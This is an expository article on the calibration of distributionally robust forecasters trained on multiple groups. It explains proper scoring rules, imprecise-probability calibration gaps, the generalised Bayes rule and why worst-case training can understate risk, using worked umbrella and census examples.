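# Calibration of robust forecasters when training and test data differ

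## Forecasts, calibration and data models

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to each possible outcome of an uncertain event, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or an 8% chance that a patient will develop heart disease within ten years. The forecaster may be a meteorologist or a computer model that takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a probability. People act on these probabilities, so they want a way to check whether they are right. The usual standard is calibration, which means, for example, that the event happens in 70% of the cases given a 70% forecast.

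When all cases come from one stable source, checking calibration is mostly a matter of counting. It is harder for a robust forecaster, which is trained to keep its losses low on the worst of several distributions. A distribution is a full account of how often each kind of case turns up. There might be one for each of the fifty US states, and calibration then concerns all fifty together. People have only samples from these distributions, some for training and some for testing, and calibration checks on the two often give different results.

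### Calibration and accuracy

For an event that either happens ($Y=1$) or does not ($Y=0$), write $X$ for the features of a case and $Q(X)$ for the probability that the forecaster states. Calibration in the ordinary sense requires

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Q(X)=q]=q$$

for every value $q$ that the forecaster uses. The left side is the frequency of the event among cases that received the forecast $q$. The features enter only through the forecast, which leaves a lot of room.

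In a town where it rains on 30 of every 100 days, a forecaster who states 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. A second forecaster looks at the sky and states 50% on half the days and 10% on the other half. It rains on 25 of the 50 days with a 50% forecast and on 5 of the 50 days with a 10% forecast, so this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and the forecasts show on which days rain is more likely.

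### Losses and scores

How much the difference matters depends on what people do with the forecasts. A loss function $\ell(a,y)$ measures how bad it is to take action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. For a choice between two actions, the cost-sensitive loss has a single parameter $c$ between 0 and 1. It assigns a loss of $c$ to a false alarm (acting as though the event will happen when it does not), $1-c$ to a miss, and 0 to a correct decision. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, with $c=0.1$. Carrying it on a dry day gives a loss of 0.1, and leaving it at home on a wet day gives a loss of 0.9.

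Given a probability $p$ of rain, carrying the umbrella has an expected loss of $(1-p)c$ and leaving it has an expected loss of $p(1-c)$. The two are equal at $p=c$, so carrying it has the lower expected loss whenever $p$ exceeds $c$. Screening for heart disease calls for a small $c$, because missing a patient is much worse than giving an unnecessary check-up. Setting $c=0.5$ weights both errors equally, and the average loss is then half the error rate.

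In the rainy town with $c=0.2$, a person who follows the base-rate forecast of 30% carries an umbrella every day and has an average loss of 0.14. If they follow the colleague's forecasts instead, they carry it on half the days and their average loss falls to 0.09.

A loss function prices actions. To grade the probabilities themselves, statisticians use a scoring rule, which assigns a penalty $S(p,y)$ to the forecast $p$ once the outcome $y$ is known. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ can do no better, in expected penalty, than to state $q$. It is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. (Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the same thing with rewards in place of penalties, so their forecaster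 maximises.) The oldest example is the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, which dates from 1950 and comes from weather forecasting. Its expected value under a true probability $q$ is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecast does not affect the second term, and the first is zero only at $p=q$, so the expected penalty is smallest there. This is not true of the absolute error $|p-y|$. Under that penalty, a forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain has an expected penalty of $0.3+0.4p$ and does best by stating 0%.

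Any loss function also yields a proper scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the actual loss from the action that minimizes expected loss under that forecast. For the cost-sensitive loss, this rule is proper but not strictly proper. With $c=0.2$, forecasts of 50% and 60% both lead to taking the umbrella, so they earn the same score whether or not it rains. The Brier score distinguishes them because it covers every cost ratio. Averaging the cost-sensitive score evenly over all values of $c$ gives $(1-p)^2/2$ when it rains and $p^2/2$ when it does not, which is half the Brier score. Other proper rules weight the cost ratios differently, and as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders even with unlimited data.

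Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that calibration metrics are useful for diagnosing a system during development, but that the finished system should be judged by a good proper score alone. For example, suppose a third forecaster in the rainy town states 60% on the days when the colleague states 50%, and 10% on the rest. This forecaster is miscalibrated, but has an average Brier score of 0.175, well below the 0.21 of the perfectly calibrated base-rate forecaster and close to the colleague's 0.17. At $c=0.2$, this forecaster's umbrella decisions are identical to the colleague's.

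The argument is sound for making decisions, but it leaves out people who need to know in advance how much loss to expect from those decisions. On the umbrella days, a 60% forecast implies an expected loss of $0.4\times0.2=0.08$. The actual average is 0.10, because half of those days stay dry. Anyone who budgeted using the forecasts would set aside too little, and good decisions would not reveal the error in advance. Fröhlich and Williamson extend this sense of calibration, in which a forecast should accurately estimate the loss from acting on it, to sets of distributions.

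### One distribution or several

Every expected value above depends on a data model, a mathematical and necessarily idealised description of how the data arise. In the textbook model, each case is an independent draw from a single joint distribution $P$ over features and outcomes. Repeated tosses of one coin fit this model well.

Fröhlich and Williamson mildly relax the assumption that every case comes from the same distribution $P$. The draws stay independent, but case $i$ comes from its own distribution $P_i$, so a sequence of cases $\omega_1,\omega_2,\dots$ has probability $P_1(\omega_1)P_2(\omega_2)\cdots$, as though each toss used a coin with a different bias. The set of distributions in the sequence then replaces $P$. Fröhlich and Williamson had studied such data in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* (2024), where they found much richer behaviour than one distribution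 allows. Both the individual draws and the long-run averages can be irregular, and the averages need not converge.

The distributions usually belong to identifiable groups. The largest experiment in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* uses census survey records from 2018 to predict, from age, marital status and similar facts, whether a person has a job. Each of the fifty states is a group with its own distribution $P_g$. States can differ in who lives there and in how likely a 60-year-old with a given education is to be working.

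A set of distributions can replace a single distribution for two quite different reasons, which the literature does not always distinguish.

One reason to use a set of distributions is ignorance. A cautious analyst who doesn't know a coin's fixed bias works with a range of values around the frequency seen so far. More tosses justify a smaller range, which shrinks to a point in the limit. Much of the work on robust training deals with the same kind of ignorance. The engineer has a finite training sample, suspects that the true distribution lies somewhere near it, and guards against every distribution in that neighbourhood.

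The second reading is that the data come from several distributions. A bigger census sample gives more precise estimates of the distributions for Ohio and Nevada, but no reason to expect the two to become the same. Fröhlich and Williamson adopt this reading for their group experiments. They add that what counts as variation between groups depends on which features the analyst records. A new feature that explains why two states differ would turn some of that variation into ordinary variation between cases.

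In practice both reasons apply, since there are fifty distributions and all of them are unknown. Fröhlich and Williamson set aside the question of how to represent this combination properly, which to their knowledge is an open problem. Their theory takes the set of distributions as given, but their experiments use only samples. Using samples in place of the distributions causes much of the trouble with calibration results for robust forecasters.

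### Training for the worst group

The standard way to train a forecaster is to pool all the data and minimise the average loss. With $G$ groups, $n_g$ cases from group $g$ and $n$ cases in all, pooled training seeks the forecaster $f$ that achieves

$$\min_f \sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ scores the stated probability directly, as the Brier score does. Large groups dominate the sum. In the census data, California has 302,640 records and Wyoming 4,552, so a small improvement for Californians can outweigh a serious failure in Wyoming.

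Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average with a maximum:

$$\min_f \max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

Suppose one group supplies 90% of the data and another supplies 10%. A forecaster with losses of 0.10 on the first group and 0.40 on the second has a pooled loss of 0.13. An alternative with losses of 0.15 and 0.20 has a pooled loss of 0.155. Pooled training selects the first forecaster because its pooled loss is lower, while group DRO selects the alternative because its worst group loss is lower.

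The widely used form of the method comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They look for the mixture of groups with the highest loss. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so no mixture can be worse than the worst single group, and it is enough to take the maximum over groups. A bound on that maximum therefore holds for any future population that mixes the same groups in new proportions, but it is not guaranteed to hold if the distribution within a group changes.

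They assume that group labels exist during training but may be missing afterwards. For example, a hospital may collect a sensitive attribute for research but be unable to ask for it at the bedside. An engineer therefore needs one forecaster for everybody rather than one per group.

Pooled training can perform very badly on the groups it neglects. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image model to tell blond hair from dark on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with four groups formed by hair colour and gender. Pooled training reached 94.8% accuracy on average on test photographs and 41.1% in the worst group. Group DRO with a strong penalty on large model weights raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy by about one percentage point compared with the ordinary pooled model. These figures measure accuracy, not calibration, and the base-rate forecaster showed that a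 model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Training data, test data and the target population

Both formulas contain the distributions $P_g$, which engineers don't know. The training program therefore minimises the same expression with each $P_g$ replaced by the empirical distribution $\hat P_g$ of the training sample from group $g$. An empirical distribution gives equal weight to every record in a sample, so an expected loss becomes a plain average. The collection $\hat P_1,\dots,\hat P_G$ is the training data model.

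The test data model is a second collection of empirical distributions, one per group, built from held-out records that the training program never sees. The CelebA experiment shows why the training data model cannot replace it. With the usual light regularisation, group DRO reached 100.0% accuracy on every group of training photographs but only 41.1% on the worst group of test photographs, the same as pooled training. The model had fitted the training photographs completely, so its accuracy on them no longer indicated its accuracy on new ones.

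The test data model is free of that fitting, but it is also a finite sample, which may be very small for a small group. Ferrer and Ramos recommend replacing the term "the true distribution" with "a reference distribution", meaning whatever stand-in the evaluator has chosen for unseen data. On their account, an average over a test set is a prediction about future cases, based on the assumption that they will resemble the sample.

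The target population is the set of cases on which people will use the forecasts. If it is the population that supplied the training and test records, the two sets of estimates differ only because of sampling and the fitting just described. Often it is a different population. For example, an employment office that used a forecaster built on 2018 census records in 2026 would be applying it to job seekers eight years later, after a pandemic. Statisticians call a difference between the populations distribution shift, and it comes in several kinds. A test set drawn from the 2018 survey would not reveal this shift, however large the test set was.

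## Measuring calibration against a set of distributions

Even if an evaluator knows every distribution exactly, the ordinary definition of calibration does not carry over to a robust forecaster. Among people with an 80% forecast of having a job, 84% might have one in Ohio and 75% in Nevada, so the forecast has no single frequency to match. Fröhlich and Williamson instead check whether, under any of the distributions, the actual average loss from following the forecasts is higher than the forecasts implied.

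### From a forecast to a stated risk

The main tool is the upper expectation, which is the largest expected value of a quantity over a set of distributions. For a quantity $Z$ and a set $\mathcal P$,

$$\overline{\mathbb E}_{\mathcal P}[Z]=\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_P[Z].$$

If a policy has an average loss of 0.08 in Ohio, 0.11 in Nevada and 0.10 in Texas, its upper expected loss over the three states is 0.11. People in finance and insurance call the same quantity a "coherent risk measure".

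The arguments below rely mostly on two properties of the upper expectation. First, adding distributions to the set never lowers the upper expectation. Second, the upper expectation of a sum is at most the sum of the upper expectations, because the distribution that is worst for one term need not be worst for the other.

A forecast can also be a set. A forecaster may give the chance of rain as 5% to 15% instead of 10%, which is called an imprecise probability. Here $\mathcal Q(x)$ denotes the set that the forecaster states for a case with features $x$. An ordinary forecast is a set with one member. Group DRO produces ordinary forecasts, even though its data model contains many distributions.

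With a set of probabilities there is no longer one expected loss per action, so people need a rule for choosing. Several exist. Fröhlich and Williamson assume a pessimistic one, under which a person takes the action whose worst expected loss over the forecast set is smallest:

$$a^*(x)=\arg\min_a\ \overline{\mathbb E}_{\mathcal Q(x)}[\ell(a,Y)].$$

They choose it partly because it treats the forecast in the same way as they treat the data, by looking at the worst case. The value of that minimum is the stated risk,

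$$r(x)=\min_a\ \overline{\mathbb E}_{\mathcal Q(x)}[\ell(a,Y)],$$

which is the loss that a person who believes the forecast should be ready for.

For the umbrella decision, both formulas reduce to arithmetic. Suppose the forecast puts the probability of rain between $\underline q$ and $\overline q$. Carrying the umbrella is worst when rain is least likely, so its worst expected loss is $c(1-\underline q)$. Leaving it at home is worst when rain is most likely, so its worst expected loss is $(1-c)\overline q$. The person takes the action with the smaller worst expected loss, which is the stated risk. The stated risk therefore depends on only one end of the interval, which is $\underline q$ if the person carries the umbrella and $\overline q$ if they leave it at home.

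### The calibration gap

The calibration gap is the upper expectation, over the data model, of the actual loss minus the stated risk:

$$\text{gap}=\overline{\mathbb E}_{\mathcal P}\big[\ell(a^*(X),Y)-r(X)\big].$$

Fröhlich and Williamson call a forecaster IP calibrated (IP stands for "imprecise probability") if the gap is zero, and sub-calibrated if the gap is zero or less. A positive gap means that under at least one distribution, people lose more on average than the forecasts led them to expect.

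They arrive at this definition through an analogy with insurance, in which the forecaster sells a policy with every recommendation. The customer pays the stated risk as a premium, and the forecaster pays whatever loss follows from the recommended action. Customers want a low premium, and the forecaster wants to stay in business. Under actuarial fairness, the usual compromise, the insurer neither gains nor loses in the long run. In practice nobody sells such a policy, and the person who acts on the forecast still bears the loss, but whether the premium would have been enough is a good test of the forecast.

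The subtraction is inside the upper expectation, so it compares each distribution's average loss with the average premium under the same distribution. A state with many hard cases has high losses, but its premiums are also high if the forecaster recognises those cases.

Fröhlich and Williamson's umbrella example uses $c=0.1$ and a data model in which the chance of rain can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15. There are no features, so the forecaster gives the same forecast every day. The expected loss is at most $0.1\times0.95=0.095$ for carrying the umbrella and at most $0.9\times0.15=0.135$ for leaving it at home. They compare the forecasts "0.15" and "0.05 to 0.15". The other two rows below follow from the same formulas.

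| Forecast | Action | Stated risk | Worst expected loss | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | leave umbrella | 0.045 | 0.135 | +0.090 |
| 0.15 | carry umbrella | 0.085 | 0.095 | +0.010 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | carry umbrella | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | carry umbrella | 0.100 | 0.095 | −0.005 |

The forecasts "0.15" and "0.05 to 0.15" lead to the same action every day, so they have the same losses and the same IP score, which is the worst expected loss, over the set of distributions, from following the forecasts. Only their stated risks differ. An insurer who charged 0.085 a day, the stated risk for "0.15", would break even where it rains on 15% of days but lose 0.01 a day where it rains on 5%. The forecast "0.15" is the optimistic one, even though it is at the rainy end of the range, because dry weather is the bad outcome once a person has decided to carry an umbrella.

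No single probability would fix this. A forecaster who states a probability of at least 0.10 recommends the umbrella, with a stated risk of at most 0.09. A forecaster who states a lower probability has a stated risk below 0.09 and recommends leaving the umbrella at home, where the loss can reach 0.135. So with this loss and data model, every forecaster who states one number is too optimistic under some distribution, and an interval is needed to get the risk right.

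Even the forecast "0.05 to 0.15" is actuarially fair only in the worst case. In a place with rain on 15% of days, the actual loss is 0.085, so customers there overpay by 0.01. When one premium covers several distributions, generally either some customers overpay or the insurer goes bankrupt somewhere. Fröhlich and Williamson accept the overpayment. They treat sub-calibration as the acceptable direction of error because they think overestimating losses suits robust and safe systems better than underestimating them. That seems right for a hospital deciding how many missed cases of heart disease to plan for, but less obviously right where exaggerating a risk would itself do harm, for example by scaring people off a useful treatment.

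### Calibration within groups of cases

A gap of zero over all cases is a weak result, because errors in different cases can cancel. In the rainy town with $c=0.2$, a forecaster might state 60% on the wetter half of the days, when the chance of rain is 50%, and 12.5% on the drier half, when it is 10%. On the wetter days people carry umbrellas and, as before, lose 0.10 on average against a stated risk of 0.08. On the drier days they leave their umbrellas at home and lose 0.08 on average against a stated risk of 0.10. The overall gap is zero, although the forecaster misstates the risk by 0.02 every day.

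The remedy is to require calibration within groups. Divide all possible cases into groups $B$ that do not overlap, and write $\mathbf 1_B$ for a quantity that is 1 inside the group and 0 outside. IP calibration within the groups means that

$$\overline{\mathbb E}_{\mathcal P}\big[\mathbf 1_B\,(\ell(a^*(X),Y)-r(X))\big]=0\quad\text{for every group }B,$$

and sub-calibration replaces "$=$" with "$\le$". These groups are groups of cases, and need not be the same as the groups, such as states, that supply the distributions in the data model.

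The size of this number depends on how common the group is. In the rainy town it is 0.01 for the umbrella days, because the error on those days is 0.02 and they make up half of all days. An evaluator who cares about rare groups can average within the group instead, which gives 0.02. The sign is the same either way, as long as the group has a positive probability under every distribution.

Fröhlich and Williamson focus mostly on groups of cases that share a recommended action. Someone advised to carry an umbrella wants to know the expected loss on days with that advice, and the average over all days is of little use. In heart screening, one such group is the patients who need no check-up according to the forecasts. All the misses occur in this group, and in an average over all patients, overstated risk among those sent for check-ups could hide understated risk among those sent home.

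If a forecaster is sub-calibrated on each of several groups, it is also sub-calibrated on any larger group made by merging them. For example, a forecaster that is sub-calibrated on weekday umbrella days and on weekend umbrella days is sub-calibrated on umbrella days as a whole. This is because the upper expectation of a sum is at most the sum of the upper expectations, which is zero or less when each term is. The converse fails, since a forecaster can be sub-calibrated on the merged group but not on every part of it, as in the rainy town example.

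A forecaster can be exactly calibrated within each group but not overall. Suppose that umbrella days contribute 0 to the difference between loss and premium in Ohio and −0.01 in Nevada, and that the other days contribute −0.01 in Ohio and 0 in Nevada. The difference in each group's worst state is 0, so the forecaster is calibrated within both groups. Over all days, the difference is −0.01 in both states, so the forecaster is sub-calibrated but not calibrated, because no single state is the worst for both groups. This could not happen with one distribution, because ordinary expectations add up.

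We can choose how fine to make the groups. Höltgen and Williamson (2023), in *On the Richness of Calibration*, identify three choices about grouping in the design of a calibration score, and a fourth about how to combine the groups' errors. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out that $d$ yes-or-no decisions allow $2^d$ combinations of choices. Predictions that gave the correct total utility for every combination would have to equal the outcomes themselves, which limits what we can ask of a forecaster.

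### The generalised Bayes rule

One forecast has a calibration guarantee for every possible loss. With a single distribution $P$, the ideal forecast for a case with features $x$ is the conditional probability $P(\cdot\mid X=x)$. With a set of distributions, the generalised Bayes rule (GBR) forecast is the set of all the conditional probabilities, one from each distribution:

$$\mathcal P|x=\{P(\cdot\mid X=x):P\in\mathcal P\}.$$

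For a 60-year-old with a given education, the GBR forecast from the census data model would contain fifty probabilities of having a job, one per state. The umbrella example has no features to condition on, so the GBR forecast is "0.05 to 0.15". The rule requires every value of the features to have positive probability under every distribution, since otherwise some of the conditional probabilities would be undefined.

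Fröhlich and Williamson prove that the GBR forecast is IP calibrated within the groups on which it conditions, whatever the loss function. This holds because the forecast does not change within such a group, so the stated risk is constant. It equals the worst expected loss of the recommended action over the conditional distributions. This is also the worst actual average loss in the group, so the difference between the stated risk and the worst actual average loss is zero.

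The recommended action depends only on the features, so each action group is a union of feature groups. The GBR forecast is therefore sub-calibrated within each action group and overall, by the rule for coarser divisions. The guarantee does not extend to groups that separate cases with the same features. For example, if the forecaster does not record occupation, the GBR forecast may still understate the losses of bus drivers.

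Many other forecasts can be calibrated for one particular loss, and some of them are bad. Suppose a person without an umbrella can walk, with a loss of 0.9 if it rains, or take a taxi, with a loss of 0.2 in any weather. The chance of rain is again between 0.05 and 0.15. A 50% forecast recommends the taxi, with a stated risk of 0.2. The actual loss is always 0.2, so the gap is zero. The GBR forecast recommends walking, with a stated risk of 0.135. Fröhlich and Williamson show that, in general, no forecast that uses the same groups and is calibrated on them has a lower stated risk than the GBR forecast in any group, so if the stated risk is treated as an insurance premium, the GBR forecast gives the lowest premium that still covers the losses.

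A calibrated forecast also limits the total loss. For losses that are never negative, the IP score is at most the sum, over the groups, of the stated risk times the group's largest probability under any distribution in the set. Suppose the stated risk is 0.09 on umbrella days and 0.03 on other days, and under every distribution umbrella days make up at most 60% of days and other days at most 70%. Then the expected loss is at most $0.054+0.021=0.075$ a day. The true limit is somewhat lower, because the two shares must add up to 100% and so can't both be at their maximum.

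When the forecaster states a different set, Fröhlich and Williamson compare forecasts that use the same groups. They treat two sets as the same if the sets differ only by mixtures of their members.

A set that leaves out part of the GBR forecast in some group, and adds nothing to it anywhere, must fail sub-calibration for at least one loss function. In the umbrella example, the forecast "0.05 to 0.12" leaves out the top of the range. With $c=0.1$ it recommends carrying the umbrella, and its stated risk of 0.095 is correct because the missing values don't affect the risk when people carry umbrellas. With $c=0.5$ it recommends leaving the umbrella at home, and its stated risk is $0.5\times0.12=0.06$, but the loss can be $0.5\times0.15=0.075$. Testing only $c=0.1$ would therefore miss the failure.

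A set that contains the whole GBR forecast is sub-calibrated for every loss, because a larger set can only raise the stated risk of whichever action it recommends. But only the GBR forecast itself is exactly calibrated for every loss, given the features that the forecaster uses.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) had reached a related conclusion in a different way. It studies rules for revising a set of distributions after an observation, and treats calibration alone as a very weak requirement because a calibrated rule can still lose all the information in the original set. It therefore looks at "sharply calibrated" rules, which are calibrated and cannot be narrowed without losing calibration. Every such rule conditions on some division of the possible observations into groups, but the division may be coarse, and for some sets of distributions the rule may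 ignore the observation altogether.

### The cost of caution

If wider sets are always safe, a forecaster who only wants to avoid understating a loss can state "0 to 1" every day. This range contains every possible GBR forecast, so it is sub-calibrated for every loss and every data model, and no weather record could show it to be too optimistic, but it gives no information.

The calibration gap may be small even when a forecast is uninformative. In the umbrella example with $c=0.3$, a person who follows the forecast "0 to 1" carries the umbrella, since the worst-case loss is then 0.3 instead of 0.7. The stated risk is 0.3 and the actual loss can be 0.285, so the gap is −0.015, which looks only mildly pessimistic. But a person who follows the GBR forecast leaves the umbrella at home and loses at most 0.105. Following the forecast "0 to 1" can therefore lead to nearly three times the necessary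 loss, even though the loss does not exceed the stated risk. When there are features to condition on, even the GBR forecast can be too cautious to have the best IP score.

For ordinary probabilities, a strictly proper scoring rule penalises both wrong and uninformative forecasts. Earlier theorems show that intervals have no such rule, because no score that returns a single real number can make the honest interval strictly better than every other statement. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) reviews several of these results. According to one of them, a score for sets of probabilities must either give up the strict incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts dominate some set forecasts.

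Fröhlich and Williamson reply that their scores are proper in the weaker sense, which the theorems allow. If the data model is $\mathcal P$ and there are no features, no forecast has a better IP score than $\mathcal P$ itself, though others may tie with it, as "0.15" ties with "0.05 to 0.15" at $c=0.1$. They prove that for any loss there is some set of distributions for which a single probability within the set's range does as well as the set itself.

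The two forecasts may not tie under a different loss. At $c=0.14$, "0.15" still leads to taking the umbrella and has an IP score of 0.133, while "0.05 to 0.15" leads to leaving it at home and has a better score of 0.129. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for every rival set, the data model has a strictly better score under some loss. An interval is therefore worth stating when many people with different losses will use the same forecast.

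They also conjecture that earlier attempts failed because most authors took the interval to express ignorance about one true distribution. If there is one true distribution, a proper score should favour that distribution's own probability, which leaves nothing for an interval to match. When the data come from several distributions, the interval can match the set of them. This explanation is plausible, but it gives no new score to people who want their intervals to express ignorance.

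*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* also criticizes the min-max approach for covering only pessimistic decision makers and for using a score that is proper but not strictly proper. In *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, Konek (2023) instead represents a forecast by the bets it makes acceptable and averages two kinds of error: accepting bets that are in fact bad, and failing to accept bets that are in fact good. The forecast "0 to 1" accepts no bets that could lose, so it makes no errors of the first kind but a great many of the second. This kind of score therefore penalizes an empty forecast, unlike the calibration gap.

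### With one distribution: decision calibration

If the data model has one distribution and the forecaster states one probability per case, the upper expectations become ordinary ones and the condition for IP calibration over all cases becomes

$$\mathbb E_P\big[\ell(a^*(X),Y)-r(X)\big]=0.$$

This is very close to decision calibration, which Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021. Fröhlich and Williamson started from insurance and later found that their definition generalises decision calibration. Unlike them, Zhao and colleagues let people choose actions with one loss function and evaluate the results with another. Fröhlich and Williamson say they know of no reason to do so, but it does have an effect. An evaluating loss that is zero for every action except one isolates the cases where that action was chosen, much as grouping by action does.

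Zhao and colleagues state that a forecaster is decision calibrated for all bounded losses exactly when the forecaster is calibrated in the ordinary sense. Fröhlich and Williamson report this result but add that they could not follow some steps of the proof. For a yes-or-no event and grouping by action there is a short argument. On days when people carry umbrellas, the loss minus the stated risk is

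$$c(1-Y)-c(1-q)=c(q-Y),$$

where $q$ is the stated probability. Calibration on umbrella days therefore means that the average forecast on those days equals the frequency of rain. Now lower $c$ a little, so that the days with one further forecast value, say 30%, join the umbrella days. If the averages match both before and after, they must match on the added days alone, which means that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Repeating this for each forecast value gives ordinary calibration.

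With one distribution, ordinary calibration is enough for everybody, no matter how much they mind a wet coat. Höltgen makes a similar point in terms of utility to explain why ordinary calibration matters. People with different utilities use different thresholds, and a forecaster who is calibrated at every forecast value serves all of them. The argument assumes that the utilities are the same every day. If umbrellas are less useful in high wind, the forecasts must also be calibrated separately on windy days. Höltgen notes that the work of Zhao and colleagues is otherwise the closest to this view, but it leaves such cases out because its losses depend only on the prediction and the outcome.

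### Other definitions for interval forecasts

"Calibrated" has other meanings for set forecasts, and a forecaster can pass under one definition and fail under another.

Some definitions assume that each case has one true distribution of outcomes and that the set expresses ignorance about it. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls a set forecast valid if it contains that true distribution. A forecast that is valid for every case is sub-calibrated for every loss, because a set that contains the true conditional probability contains the GBR forecast of a data model with one member. But nobody can observe the true distribution for a single person, only whether that person has a job.

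*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) uses a weaker condition that can be tested with data. The set contains the predictions of several models and all weighted averages of them, and the condition is that at least one of these combinations is calibrated. The paper treats this as a necessary condition for validity. If it rains on 10% of days, two models that always predict 5% and 15% would pass, because their average of 10% is calibrated. The test therefore doesn't directly check the risk stated by someone who uses the worst case in the set.

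Höltgen does without a true distribution altogether and defines calibration on a finite list of cases. Each forecast is an interval from $\underline p_i$ to $\overline p_i$, each outcome $y_i$ is 1 or 0, and the forecasts are imprecisely calibrated if

$$\sum_i\underline p_i\ \le\ \sum_i y_i\ \le\ \sum_i\overline p_i.$$

A forecaster who states "0.05 to 0.15" on 100 days passes if it rains on between 5 and 15 of them. Someone who carried an umbrella every day, with $c=0.1$, would then have a total loss between 8.5 and 9.5, or at most 0.095 a day. This matches the risk stated in the earlier table. Höltgen derives a general range for total utility the same way, using the lower probabilities for the lower limit. This is correct for a person with an umbrella, for whom rain is the better outcome, but for a person without one the lower probabilities give the upper limit.

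Like sub-calibration, this definition does not penalize wide intervals, and Höltgen notes that the forecast "0 to 1" always passes. It differs by checking both ends of the interval regardless of how people use the forecast. If it rains on 15 of the 100 days, "0.05 to 0.12" fails, although its stated risk was sufficient for everyone with $c=0.1$.

The larger difference appears when the cases come from several distributions. Suppose it rains on 5 of 100 days in one town and 15 of 100 in another, and a forecaster states exactly 0.10 every day in both. The forecasts add up to 20 over the 200 days and it rains 20 times, so the forecaster passes Höltgen's test on the pooled list. With $c=0.2$, people in both towns leave their umbrellas at home, with a stated risk of 0.08. People in the wetter town lose an average of 0.12 a day, so the calibration gap there is 0.04. Höltgen's test detects this gap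 only if the evaluator applies it to each town separately.

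## Why a forecaster trained for the worst case can be miscalibrated

If two towns have different chances of rain, a forecaster who states the same chance for both must be wrong in at least one. Robust training minimises the worst expected loss, which does not ensure that the stated risks are high enough in both towns. The forecast that minimises this loss is usually the conditional probability under the distribution that is hardest to predict, and its stated risks can be too low under the others. This can happen even when the engineer knows every distribution exactly and puts no limit on the form of the forecaster, so more data or a larger model would not prevent it.

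### The hardest mixture

How hard a distribution is to predict depends on the loss function. Its generalised entropy is the lowest expected loss that a person who knows the distribution can achieve. For a person who also sees the features of each case, it is

$$H_\ell(P\mid X)=\mathbb E_P\Big[\min_a\ \mathbb E_P[\ell(a,Y)\mid X]\Big].$$

For the umbrella decision with a chance of rain $p$ and no features, the entropy is the smaller of $(1-c)p$ and $c(1-p)$. It peaks at $p=c$, where the two choices have equal expected loss. With $c=0.1$, the hardest chance of rain is 10%, and the entropy there is 0.09. For the Brier score, the entropy is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 50%. The entropy also peaks at 50% for the log-loss, a strictly proper score that penalises a forecaster by $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability they gave to what happened.

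Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe a game in which an opponent called Nature picks a distribution from a set that includes all mixtures of its members, and the decision maker picks an action without knowing Nature's choice. Under broad conditions, Nature does best to pick the distribution with the highest entropy, and some best response to that distribution also minimises the decision maker's worst expected loss. Mathematicians had known this for the log-loss for over twenty years, and Grünwald and Dawid extended it to other losses.

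Fröhlich and Williamson use this result to find the best robust forecast. Let $P^*$ be the mixture of the distributions with the highest entropy. Suppose that every value of the features has positive probability under $P^*$, and that one action is the unique best response for each value. Then the forecast

$$f^*(x)=P^*(\cdot\mid X=x)$$

has the lowest possible IP score, even compared with forecasts that are sets.

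The argument has two parts. First, no forecaster can have an IP score below $H_\ell(P^*\mid X)$. By the definition of entropy, every forecaster's loss under $P^*$ is at least this high. Since $P^*$ is a mixture, that loss is an average of the forecaster's losses under the members of the mixture, so its loss under at least one member must also be at least this high.

Second, $f^*$ never loses more than this. If it lost more under some distribution $P$ than under $P^*$, we could mix a little of $P$ into $P^*$. With finitely many actions, the unique best responses stay the best if the change is small enough. The lowest achievable loss under the new mixture would then be the loss of $f^*$, which is higher than before. But $P^*$ has the highest entropy of any mixture, so no such $P$ can exist.

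The second half fails if two actions tie, as they do in the earlier umbrella example with $c=0.1$ and a chance of rain between 5% and 15%. The hardest chance is 10%, and at that forecast carrying the umbrella and leaving it at home have the same expected loss, although leaving it at home has the higher worst expected loss. Fröhlich and Williamson also construct a case in which no single probability is good enough. One action has a loss of 2 in the first state of the world and 7 in the second, another has losses of 6 and 3, and a compromise has losses of 4 and 5. Someone who has no idea which state will occur should take the compromise, because its worst loss of 5 is the lowest of the three. But whatever probability is forecast, one of the other two actions is at least as good as the compromise, so no single forecast makes the compromise the clear choice.

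When a forecaster is trained on a strictly proper score, the true conditional probability is the only best forecast, so ties are not a problem. Group DRO usually trains on such a score, so the result describes the method's aim fairly well.

The hardest mixture need not match any of the groups. Suppose that it rains on 20% of days in one town and 70% in another, and the forecaster has no features to use. Under the Brier score, the hardest mixture has a 50% chance of rain, so the best robust forecast is 50% every day, which doesn't match the frequency in either town. This forecast implies an expected Brier score of 0.25, which is the actual average in both towns. But for someone who loses $c=0.2$ by carrying an umbrella on a dry day, it implies an expected loss of 0.10 from carrying one, while the average loss in the drier town is 0.16.

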